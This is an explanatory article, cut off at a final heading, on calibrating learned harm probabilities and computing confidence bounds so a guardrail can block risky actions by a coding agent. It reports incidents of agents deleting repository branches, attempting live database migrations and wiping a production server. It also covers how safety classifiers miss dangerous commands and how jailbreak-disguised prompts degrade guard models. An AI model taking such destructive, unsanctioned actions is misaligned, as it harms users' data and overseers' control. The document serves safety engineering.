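# Calibrated confidence bounds on learned harm probabilities, and how they let an agent act cautiously

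## Harm probabilities, calibration and confidence bounds

A harm probability is the chance that an action taken in a given situation leads to an outcome defined beforehand as harm. A machine-learning model can estimate this probability for each action that an automated system is about to take, and the system can hold back when the estimate is too high. But the estimate may be wrong, and a designer who relies on it needs to know by how much. Calibration, which began with meteorologists checking rain forecasts, compares estimates with how often the predicted outcomes occurred. Confidence bounds give an upper limit on the true probability, with a stated chance that the limit is too low.

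Interest in bounding harm probabilities for AI systems comes partly from a weakness of ordinary testing. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes safety tests as spot checks. They can reveal a problem, but passing them may only mean that the testers never tried the dangerous case. He proposes instead computing an upper bound on the probability of harm at run time, for each action in its context, and rejecting the action if the bound is too high. A check that blocks actions this way is called a guardrail.

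### What counts as harm

Estimating a harm probability requires a definition of the harm. The harm event H is a yes-or-no outcome, with H = 1 if the harm occurs within a stated period and H = 0 if it does not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires only this, so its mathematics works with any definition of harm that has this form. The harm probability is then P(H = 1 | context, action). A yes-or-no outcome reflects severity only crudely, since losing a scratch file and losing a customer database both count as 1 unless the designer defines H to exclude the smaller loss.

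One example of harm is irreversible data loss caused by a software agent, a program that uses a language model to propose and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another that attempted migrations against a live production database. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, which relays a Swedish newspaper's sources, an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a television competition in 2026. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to recut everything from raw footage. The broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. With a working backup, the same deletion would have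 been only a nuisance, so a harm probability must be assigned to an action in its context rather than to a command alone.

People may notice a missing file only weeks later, so if the period were one day, many real losses would be recorded as harmless. If it were a year, the designers would have to wait that long to learn whether today's commands did any damage. Suppose they choose thirty days.

They also have to decide what to compare the action with, because some data would have vanished anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give an example in *Counterfactual harm* of how this choice can change the harm probability. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if they go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and leaves the other 40% as they were. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so if H is "the patient dies", both treatments have a harm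 probability of 20%. If H is instead "the patient dies and would have lived untreated", the first treatment has a harm probability of zero and the second 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered by themselves. This version of H is closer to what doctors care about, but it is harder to estimate because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. Outcome statistics alone cannot determine this probability, so estimating it requires a causal model.

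Whether an action counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with, and doing nothing is not always the natural comparison. Richens and colleagues allow any default action, such as a placebo or the standard clinical policy. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm against a default level of well-being and accept that people will disagree about the default. In one of their cases, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its driver would need up to ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The car did him no harm compared with doing nothing, which would have injured him far worse. But the driver insists that he would have swerved and escaped uninjured if alerted, and the car did harm him compared with that outcome. Beckers and colleagues also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley,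 who considered the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

A guardrail can work without resolving that dispute if its designers commit to one event and one default. In the scheme proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the designers specify the event H, and the guardrail measures how much releasing an output, compared with withholding it, raises the log-odds of H, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of H. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for about 2.3 and a rise from 10% to 11% for only about 0.1, although the two are nearly equal in percentage points. The scheme assumes that withholding is the conservative option. Where abstaining carries its own risks, the paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold, and an agent needs a conservative default action.

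For the software agent, let H = 1 if running a command leads, within thirty days, to the permanent loss of data that would have survived had the agent not run it. Not acting then has a harm probability of zero by definition, and the designers can compare each command's harm probability with a fixed limit. However, this definition excludes losses that the guardrail causes by blocking a command, such as the loss of files that the command would have copied off a failing disk.

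### Calibration is weaker than accuracy

A harm estimate is a learned model's prediction of the harm probability. To check these estimates, the designers keep a calibration set of labelled cases out of training. Suppose this set holds 3,000 past commands, each labelled with whether harm followed, and the designers sort them into three groups by the model's scores.

| Score group | Commands | Harms | Observed frequency |
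|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| High | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| All | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% |

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration. In the present terms, an estimator is calibrated if, for every value a that it produces,

E[H | estimate = a] = a.

Since H is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the frequency of harm, so 2% of the commands with an estimate of 2% turn out to be harmful.

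A calibrated model can still be useless as a guardrail. Suppose a model gives every command a 2.5% probability of harm, which is the overall frequency, or base rate. The model is calibrated because 2.5% of the commands with that estimate are harmful. But a limit of 1% blocks every command, including the thousand in the low group that did no damage, and a limit of 3% lets every command through, including those in the group where about one in eight destroys data. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day of the year. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster may well be calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

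What the constant forecast lacks is the power to tell cases apart. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) treats this power, discrimination, as a property separate from calibration. Other writers call it sharpness, and Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, set out how the two combine in the average squared gap between estimate and outcome:

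mean squared error = variance of H − sharpness + miscalibration.

The variance of H does not depend on the model. Each estimate has a corresponding harm frequency, which is how often harm occurs among the cases given that estimate. Sharpness is the variance of this frequency across cases, and miscalibration is the average squared difference between the estimate and this frequency.

For the 3,000 commands, the variance of H is 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.0244. The constant forecast has no sharpness and no miscalibration, so its error is also 0.0244. A model that gives each group its own observed frequency is equally well calibrated on these records but has a sharpness of about 0.0018, so its error is 0.0226. This reduces squared error by only about 7%, which anyone who judges a harm model by its average error could easily overlook, but it lets a guardrail identify the dangerous group.

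Many other calibrated estimators fall between the constant forecast and a perfect one. Gupta and colleagues prove that an estimator is perfectly calibrated exactly when the cases can be sorted into groups so that each estimate equals the average outcome in its group. For instance, the low and middle groups together have 15 recorded harms in 2,500 commands, or 0.6%. A model that estimates 0.6% for all of them is calibrated on the records, even though the middle commands cause harm 1% of the time. The high group may likewise contain some commands that almost always destroy data and others that hardly ever do. Calibration concerns the average over cases that share an estimate, and it is harder to say whether anyone can bound the risk of a single command.

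### From an estimate to an upper bound

Calibration is defined in terms of true frequencies, but the designers have only a sample. Suppose one command in a batch of 100 caused harm, and 100 commands in a second batch of 10,000 did. Both batches give an estimate of 1%, but the first estimate would have been zero if a single command had been harmless.

An upper bound expresses the difference. It is a number U, computed from the data, that the harm probability exceeds only with a small stated chance. That chance is the error probability δ:

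P(harm probability ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 5%, the upper bound on the harm probability is about 4.7% for 1 harm in 100 cases. If the true probability were 4.7%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one harm about 5% of the time, and less often if the probability were higher. For 100 harms in 10,000 cases, the bound is about 1.2%. This is close to the estimate of 1% that both samples give, whereas the bound from the smaller sample is almost five times that estimate. Both bounds assume that the cases are independent draws from the same source as the commands the agent will face next.

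Samples in this field are often small, because dangerous actions are rare and someone has to catch and label them. When Anthropic measured how many real dangerous actions its guardrail for coding agents let through, it had 52 examples, and the guardrail missed 17% of them, or about nine. The same calculation gives an upper bound of roughly 28% on the miss rate. Even that bound makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excluded actions that nobody noticed.

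The bound U = 100% is valid whatever the data, but it is worthless because an agent that relied on it would never act. To be useful, a bound must be as low as possible given the data while failing at a rate of at most δ.

Gupta and colleagues link confidence bounds to calibration by loosening the definition of calibration. An estimator is approximately calibrated, with margin ε and error probability δ, if its estimate lies within ε of the corresponding harm frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding ε to the estimate then gives an upper bound on that frequency. If the margin is 0.5 percentage points, a command with an estimated harm probability of 0.8% has an upper bound of 1.3%, so its estimate meets a 1% limit but its upper bound does not.

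### Two meanings of 95%

The bounds of 4.7% and 1.2% are confidence bounds, which people routinely misread. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* defines a 95% confidence interval for an unknown quantity θ as two endpoints, computed from the data, that enclose θ with probability 95%. The probability is over the data, since θ is fixed and the endpoints vary from sample to sample. An upper bound is the one-sided case, with only the top endpoint. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that the 95% is a long-run property of the method, meaning that over many repetitions about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Getting a bound of 4.7% from this particular sample does not imply that the harm probability has a 95% chance of being below 4.7%.

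Saying that a harm probability has a 95% chance of lying below some value requires a Bayesian credible interval. The reasoner starts with a prior, which is a distribution of belief over possible harm probabilities, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. A 95% credible upper bound is the value below which 95% of the posterior lies. Most people want a bound with this meaning, but its value depends on the prior.

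The credible bound can depend heavily on the prior. For the batch with 1 harm in 100 commands, a prior that treats all harm probabilities from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a credible bound of 4.6%, almost the same as the confidence bound. If the prior also carries the weight of 998 more harmless commands, perhaps because the engineers know a similar system well, the credible bound falls to about 0.43%. An agent with a limit of 1% may now act, even though the data are the same. No one could tell from the calculation if the engineers' confidence was misplaced. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* warns against assuming that the two kinds of interval agree, because they can differ markedly and the only way to know that they coincide is to prove it.

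A second distinction is between uncertainty due to ignorance and uncertainty due to chance. For example, an agent proposes to delete a directory. The chance of permanent loss is 0.1% if last night's backup worked and 30% if the backup has been failing silently. The engineers think it 95% likely that the backup works, so the average harm probability is about 1.6%. Most of this uncertainty is ignorance, and looking at the backup log would replace 1.6% with something close to 0.1% or 30%. A different command might destroy data whenever it collides with another process, which happens at random 1.6% of the time. Its harm probability is the same, but no inspection beforehand would reduce it because the collisions are random.

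An upper bound on the probability of harm protects against this kind of ignorance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous fails if that member is in the minority, but the highest harm probability that any member gives is always at least as high as the true one. Each theory represents a world model, a hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. In practice, world models are not equally plausible, so the method must account for their posterior weights. It also depends on the correct model being among those considered.

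### The rule for acting

The designers now choose a risk limit C, the highest harm probability at which they will let the agent act. For the software agent, let C be 1%. The basic rule is short:

act if U ≤ C; otherwise use the fallback.

The fallback is what the agent does when the guardrail blocks an action. The agent may do nothing, ask a person, or follow a policy already known to be safe.

The rule blocks the high score group. It also blocks the middle group, because the observed frequency of harm there is 1% and any bound that allows for sampling error must be higher. The low group passes only if its 1,000 harmless commands support a low enough bound. Two thirds of the commands in the records would go to the fallback, although 1,925 of those 2,000 did no harm. Whether an agent should accept blocking so many harmless commands, or act on the average estimate instead, is a separate dispute.

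The safety gained by blocking an action depends heavily on the fallback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a widely used guardrail whose classifier decides whether to block an action but does not bound the probability of harm. After a block, the coding agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval of commands. Anthropic's own experiment gives reason to doubt that asking a person is the cautious choice. A research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An agent that needs approval for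 two commands in three reaches its fiftieth prompt by the seventy-fifth command.

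## Calibrating a learned harm estimate against recorded outcomes

### Collecting the outcomes

Each of the 3,000 commands in the calibration set needs a label that records whether running it led to permanent data loss within thirty days. An agent already in use usually works under some check, perhaps an older classifier or a person who approves commands by hand, which blocks many of the commands the agent proposes. Nobody can label the blocked commands because they never ran, so the calibration set contains only commands that the check let through.

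Suppose the high-score group began as 1,000 commands, and reviewers refused the 500 that looked worst to them, based on details the model's score does not capture, such as the name of a production server. The other 500 ran and caused 60 losses, a rate of 12%. If half of the refused commands would have destroyed data, the true rate for the whole group is 310 in 1,000, or 31%. Collecting ten times as many commands in the same way would still give an estimate of about 12%. Labelling the refused commands harmless because no loss followed them would lower the estimate further, to 6%.

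The easiest remedy is to keep the old check and put the new guardrail behind it. The guardrail then judges only commands that the reviewers have approved, and 12% is a fair estimate for those. This works as long as the reviewers keep refusing the same things, but they may stop doing so once they know that a second check will catch their mistakes. The designers can also run blocked commands on a disposable copy of the system, or let a small random share of them run for real. If they let one blocked command in twenty run, they count each of these outcomes twenty times in the estimate. This weighting makes the estimate noisy, and the designers will have knowingly run commands that somebody had reason to stop.

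When a bad outcome does almost no harm, every candidate action can be run and its outcome recorded. In *Look Before You Restore*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether an image-restoration tool would make a picture worse, and tested it on 2,147 candidate actions. They ran all of them, since an agent can always throw a spoiled copy away.

Labels can also be wrong. Let q be the true harm probability in a group. If investigators catch a share s of the harms and wrongly blame a share f of the harmless commands, then

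recorded rate = s·q + f·(1 − q).

The middle group's recorded rate is 1%. If investigators catch only two thirds of the losses and never blame a harmless command, the true rate is 1.5%. If they catch every loss but wrongly blame one harmless command in 200, the true rate is about 0.5%. Harmless commands are so much more common than harmful ones that even this small error rate produces about half of the recorded harms.

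A confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the labels. The designers can correct for missed harms if they know what fraction they miss. To estimate this, they might plant some losses and count how many the investigators find. If the investigators find at least two thirds of losses, dividing an upper bound on the recorded rate by two thirds gives an upper bound on the true rate. Commands less than thirty days old have no label yet, and they are easily miscounted as harmless because the database shows no loss for them.

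### Training with a proper scoring rule

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that compares each estimate with the outcome. Suppose a command's true harm probability is q and the model's estimate is p. The squared loss, or Brier score, is (p − H)². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the estimate p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probability q. The logarithmic loss is −ln p if harm follows and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has the slope −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

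Some reasonable-looking losses are not minimized in expectation by the true probability. Let q be the true probability of harm, p the estimate, and H the outcome, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected absolute error, the average of |p − H|, is q + (1 − 2q)p. When q is below one half, this grows with p, so the best estimate is zero. For a command with a 12% chance of destroying data, an estimate of 12% has an expected absolute error of 0.21, while an estimate of zero has one of only 0.12. A model trained with this loss would learn to assign almost every command a harm probability of zero.

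The two proper losses differ in how heavily they count a confident mistake. Take the same command and three possible estimates.

| Estimate (true probability 12%) | Expected squared loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.106 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 0.120 | 0.83 |

The squared loss hardly distinguishes an estimate of 1% from one of 0.1%, so the logarithmic loss is better suited to rare harms. Language models also minimise the logarithmic loss when they learn to predict the next word.

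Developers often give harmful cases extra weight so that rare events have enough influence on training, but this can make a proper loss improper. Zhang and colleagues weighted severe harms five times as heavily as other outcomes. If the true probability of harm is q and harmful cases have weight w, the expected logarithmic loss is lowest at an estimate of p = wq/(wq + 1 − q). At w = 5, a true probability of 1% therefore produces an estimate of 4.8%. The error is on the cautious side and preserves the order of the estimates, so a later correction can remove it. Without that correction, anyone who reads the output as a probability will overestimate the risk.

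Theory also gives a reason to expect calibration from a proper loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model's confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if adjusting its answer probabilities based only on that confidence can't lower its logarithmic loss. For example, if answers given with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss. They assume that ordinary training already makes such easy improvements. This is plausible for a model trained on vast amounts of text, but less so for a harm model whose training data include only 75 harms.

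### Recalibrating on held-out cases

A trained model tends to fit its training cases too well, so the designers correct its estimates using cases it has never seen. They then need another set of unseen cases to test the correction. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* describes a model for emergency patients whose Brier score for predicting death fell from 0.0212 to 0.0043 after recalibration. But the paper uses the same patients' outcomes to fit and test the correction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would hold for new patients.

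Platt scaling corrects every estimate with one formula, written in terms of log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b.

The designers choose a and b to minimise the logarithmic loss on the calibration set. Temperature scaling is even simpler and divides the log-odds by a single number T. With T = 2, an estimate of 0.1% becomes 3.1%, one of 99.9% becomes 96.9%, and one of 50% stays the same. This helps when a model's estimates are too extreme. However, a T above 1 raises every estimate below 50%, so temperature scaling works poorly for a model that consistently overestimates a rare harm. Platt scaling can lower all the estimates by adjusting b.

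Both methods fit only one or two numbers, so a few hundred cases can be enough, and both preserve the ranking as long as a or T is positive. In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system that scores the tool calls of language-model agents, Platt scaling cut the average gap between estimates and observed frequencies from 0.085 to 0.013. The test set had only 128 synthetic cases in 15 groups, an average of eight or nine per group. Eight cases with no harm are compatible with a harm probability as high as 31%, so the improvement is weak evidence of accuracy at any one level of risk. *NEXUS* treats its plot of these groups as a qualitative check.

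Recalibrating with a formula of the wrong shape can make decisions worse. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models that predicted clinical outcomes such as sepsis, and found that their raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Platt scaling compressed these probabilities into a narrow range. For two of the three diseases, decisions based on the corrected estimates had a lower net benefit than those based on the raw ones. Gupta and colleagues prove that no scaling method of this kind can guarantee calibration for every possible source of data.

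Histogram binning sorts cases into groups by score and, instead of using the formula, replaces each score with the frequency of harm in its group. The table of 3,000 commands already does this. Groups of equal width work poorly when harms are rare, because with ten groups almost every command falls between 0 and 10%. Gupta and colleagues recommend groups with roughly equal numbers of cases, and they set the boundaries with one part of the calibration set and count the harms in another. If the designers instead drew the upper edge of the low group just below the lowest-scoring harmful command, that group would have no harms simply because of where they drew the edge. In the running example, we assume the boundaries came from an earlier batch.

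Isotonic regression chooses the groups from the data, assuming only that the harm probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error by merging neighbouring groups whose harm rates are out of order. If five successive groups of 100 commands have 1, 3, 2, 6 and 5 harms, the corrected estimates are 1%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 5.5% and 5.5%. Isotonic regression can fit almost any shape of error, but it needs more cases than Platt scaling and gives the same estimate to some commands that the model had scored differently. It also assigns a harm probability of exactly zero to every command that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one.

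Venn-Abers prediction deals with that false certainty by fitting the isotonic curve twice for each new command, once with the command added to the calibration set as harmless and once with it added as harmful. This produces two estimates, p₀ and p₁. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the estimate that matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated at any sample size. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, but it hardly matters when the two are close. If the three score groups stand in for the isotonic steps, a new command in the low group gets 0/1,001 and 1/1,001, or zero and 0.1%. The gap between them reflects how much one more case could move the estimate. With 1,000 cases, a valid 95% upper bound on the harm probability is three times the larger estimate, which people may easily mistake for that bound.

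Experimental comparisons give some support to the flexible methods. Isotonic regression and beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling, both led to better decisions than Platt scaling for the language models with clinical predictions. Beta calibration was the best overall because it avoided ties. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compared isotonic, beta and Venn-Abers calibration on two models that predict whether a driver is about to change lanes. All three reduced the error, and isotonic regression reduced it most for both models. These results come from other fields, so they are a weak guide to how a method will handle 75 harms in 3,000 commands. Binning has a separate advantage for a guardrail because each estimate is a frequency in a fixed group, and statisticians have known how to bound such frequencies since the 1930s.

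### Bounding the rate in each group

The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound. For k harms among n independent cases, it is the harm probability U at which a sample would contain k harms or fewer with probability exactly δ:

P(at most k harms in n cases, if the harm probability is U) = δ.

With no harms, this reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. For the low group, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. Finding U for the other groups requires a computer or a statistical table. This bound is valid for small samples and rare events, unlike bounds based on the bell curve. It is slightly cautious because the number of harms is always a whole number.

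| Score group | Observed frequency | 95% bound, each alone | 95% bounds, all three together | Closed-form bounds, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Middle | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| High | 12% | 15% | 15.5% | 20% |

The middle group's estimate of 1.0% just meets the risk limit of 1%, but its bound of 1.5% exceeds it. A guardrail using the estimate would therefore allow 1,500 commands that one using the bound would block. If investigators might be missing a third of the losses, the middle group's bound rises to 2.3% and the low group's to 0.45%, so the low group still meets the limit.

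Each bound has up to a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of the three fails can reach about 14%. The designers can make all three hold together with 95% confidence by giving each a third of the error probability, δ/3 or about 1.7%. The bounds then rise only slightly, to 0.4%, 1.7% and 15.5%. Even with twenty groups, a group with no harms in 1,000 commands would have a bound of only 0.6%.

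The last column comes from a formula that Gupta and colleagues use to prove their results about binning. With B groups, n cases in a given group and a variance V among its labels, the formula limits the gap between the true rate and the observed frequency to

√(2V ln(3B/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3B/δ)/n

in all the groups at once. It is convenient for proofs because it shows how the gap shrinks as n grows. For the low group V is zero, but the second term alone is 1.6%, so a guardrail with this bound would block all 3,000 commands. Part of the difference arises because the formula also limits how far the true rate can fall below the observed one, but most of it comes from the approximations that make the formula simple. Whether the agent may act at all can thus depend on which valid bound its designers happen to use.

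All of these bounds assume that the designers fixed the sample size beforehand. If they instead keep collecting commands until the bound first drops below 1%, they are more likely to stop during a lucky run, and the true error probability exceeds 5%. Gupta and colleagues give a formula that remains valid however the designers decide when to stop. For the 1,000 harmless commands in the low group, it gives a bound of about 3%, so for samples of this size it is better to choose n in advance.

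The first theorem of Gupta and colleagues connects such intervals with calibration in both directions. If an estimator is approximately calibrated with margin ε and error probability δ, the range within ε of each estimate is a level 1 − δ confidence interval for the corresponding harm frequency. Conversely, given a confidence interval for the harm frequency at each score, replacing each score with the midpoint of its interval yields an approximately calibrated estimator whose margin ε is half the width of the widest interval.

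Converting separate intervals into a single calibration margin, and then back into bounds, can make the bounds much looser. Two-sided exact intervals that hold for all three groups together run from 0 to 0.5%, from 0.5% to 1.8% and from 8.8% to 15.9%. Their midpoints are about 0.2%, 1.1% and 12.3%, and half the widest interval is 3.6 percentage points. By the theorem, these midpoints are calibrated to within 3.6 points. Adding that margin to the low group's 0.2% gives an upper bound of 3.8%, compared with 0.5% from its own interval. A single margin has to cover the group with the widest interval, so a guardrail should keep the separate intervals. Bounding the risk of a single command, rather than a group's average, would take further assumptions.

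### How an average error hides dangerous cases

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. It plots the average estimate in each group against the observed frequency of harm, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are groups where harm is more common than the model predicts. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

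ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |average estimate − observed frequency|.

Because the ECE weights each group by its size, the estimate for a small group can be badly wrong without raising the ECE much. For example, a model might correctly estimate a 0.1% chance of harm for 9,950 of 10,000 commands, but estimate 0.5% for the other 50 when 40% of them destroy data. The ECE would be only 0.2 percentage points. But a guardrail with a 1% limit would approve all 10,000 commands, and those 50 would cause about 20 losses, twice as many as all the others combined.

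Zhang and colleagues' image-restoration model has a milder form of this fault. Its harm probabilities had a seemingly moderate ECE of 0.106. But in the groups with the lowest estimates, which are the ones a cautious agent picks its actions from, about 30% of actions did harm, more than the model predicted. Even a barely measurable loss of image quality counted as harm, but about half of the harmful actions across the whole test did severe damage. The extra weight on harmful cases cannot explain the low estimates, because it should have raised them. Zhang and colleagues advise using the probabilities only to rank actions.

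Many papers on classifiers calculate the ECE by grouping cases by the model's confidence in its verdict, whichever verdict it is, and comparing that confidence with accuracy. This can hide even more error, because estimates of 2% and 98% harm both express 98% confidence and so fall into the same group. Suppose 500 commands have an estimate of 2% and 4% of them are harmful, while another 500 have an estimate of 98% and all of them are harmful. The verdicts are right in 980 of 1,000 cases, which matches the 98% confidence, so the ECE is zero even though the model's harm estimate for the commands it approves is half the true rate.

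The grouping also affects the result in other ways, because wide groups hide errors that cancel within them and very small groups show gaps that are only noise. A proper score doesn't need groups, but it combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average Brier score of 0.0838 for predicting 18 respiratory pathogens. The score is low, but always predicting each pathogen's base rate would score 0.0847, which is almost as good.

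Using several measures together makes bad failures easier to spot. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. Two of them, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4, had almost the same ECE, at 12.6% and 12.7%, but their logarithmic losses were 0.50 and 1.69. A gap of that size suggests that Llama Guard 4 gave more verdicts that were both wrong and nearly certain. The paper also measures such errors directly, as the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. For an agent's guardrail, the measure to watch would be how often the actions it would approve lead to harm.

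### How well calibrated current models are

Most published measurements are of guard models, which predict whether annotators would label a text unsafe, not whether an action caused a recorded loss. The results are therefore evidence about how reliable such probabilities are in general, but only indirect evidence about the chance that a command destroys data.

Lek and colleagues tested 13 models on seven datasets kept out of training and found average calibration errors between 8.75% and 25.8%. Their own model had the lowest average error. It compares how well the text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe", instead of predicting a verdict directly. Errors also varied widely between datasets. Granite Guardian 2B, a small model, had an error of 5% on one set of responses and 65% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a mosquito.

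The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how common harmful cases are. Lek and colleagues' model turns its comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 2.5% of cases are harmful, as in the running example, an estimate of 90% that is perfectly fitted under that assumption corresponds to a real probability of about 19%. Recalibrating on local outcomes would correct this.

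Unfamiliar inputs make calibration worse. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on public benchmarks and found average calibration errors between 11% and 29%. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On prompts disguised by jailbreak attacks to get forbidden requests past a model's safeguards, the best classifier, WildGuard, still had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Its error on responses to such attacks ranged from 9% to 37%, depending on which language model wrote the response.

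Temperature scaling helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, because developers often have no labelled cases from the setting where they will use the model. The original Llama Guard's calibration error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

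Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers train language models after the initial text-prediction stage. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models with only the initial training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were no worse than large ones. Many models with further training were overconfident. One comparison isolates the cause fairly well because it follows a single model through two stages of further training. The model's calibration stayed largely intact after it was trained to imitate good answers, which uses a proper loss, but it became significantly miscalibrated after it was then trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, which does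 not use a proper loss.

Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics problems. Models with only the initial training became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when many samples gave other answers. These questions had known answers, so the same pattern may not carry over to estimates of harm.

Further training does not always worsen calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases of the same text, which cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%. But the errors were large to begin with, and one variant of the training still left an average calibration error of 0.29 across all the models tested.

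General-purpose language models can also overestimate a person's risk. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* had GPT and Gemini models estimate whether each of about 2,200 students would screen positive for depression. According to the paper's figures, an estimate of 50% corresponded to an actual rate of about 28% for GPT and 23% for Gemini. Their Brier scores were 0.157 and 0.167, worse than the 0.129 for XGBoost, a conventional method that combines decision trees. A guardrail with this fault would block too much, which is safer than the opposite error but may tempt users to switch it off.

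The method of obtaining the probability also matters. A developer can ask the model to write down a probability or read off the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two methods on 2,487 exam questions, and the probabilities read from the model had better Brier scores for every model tested. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which written probabilities were better calibrated for models with further training. The safest course is to record both and check which fits the local outcomes better.

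*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with further training are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. If this extends to commands, an agent that rates its own commands will underestimate their danger, so the estimate should come from a separate model, or at least from a separate prompt that hides where the command came from.

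A model's ranking of cases tends to stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions, even when its probabilities do not. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was correct and tested them on unseen datasets. The best calibration error was 0.206, a gap of about twenty percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but all the models still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones well. A developer can therefore keep an existing model's scores and replace its probabilities with frequencies and bounds from local records, as in the table of 3,000 commands. The new numbers stay valid only while the commands remain similar. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), the precision of a fixed rule for accepting answers fell to 75% when requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the traffic.

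## Why the risk of a single case cannot be bounded without assumptions

### One average, many possible risks

The upper bound of 1.5% for the middle score group applies only to the group's average. Each command in the group might have a 1% chance of destroying data, or one command in every 100 might be certain to destroy data while the rest are safe. The records would look the same in both cases, because each command ran once and either did damage or did not.

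*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one can tell from a record of wet and dry days which world they are in.

If the designers care only about how many losses occur over thousands of commands, they can ignore the difference, because both versions of the middle group lose data equally often. The difference matters when a single loss would be intolerable. It also matters if the agent tends to choose the dangerous commands in a group, perhaps because they finish the task faster, since the group's past average then no longer describes the commands the agent runs.

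### Intervals that must work for every distribution

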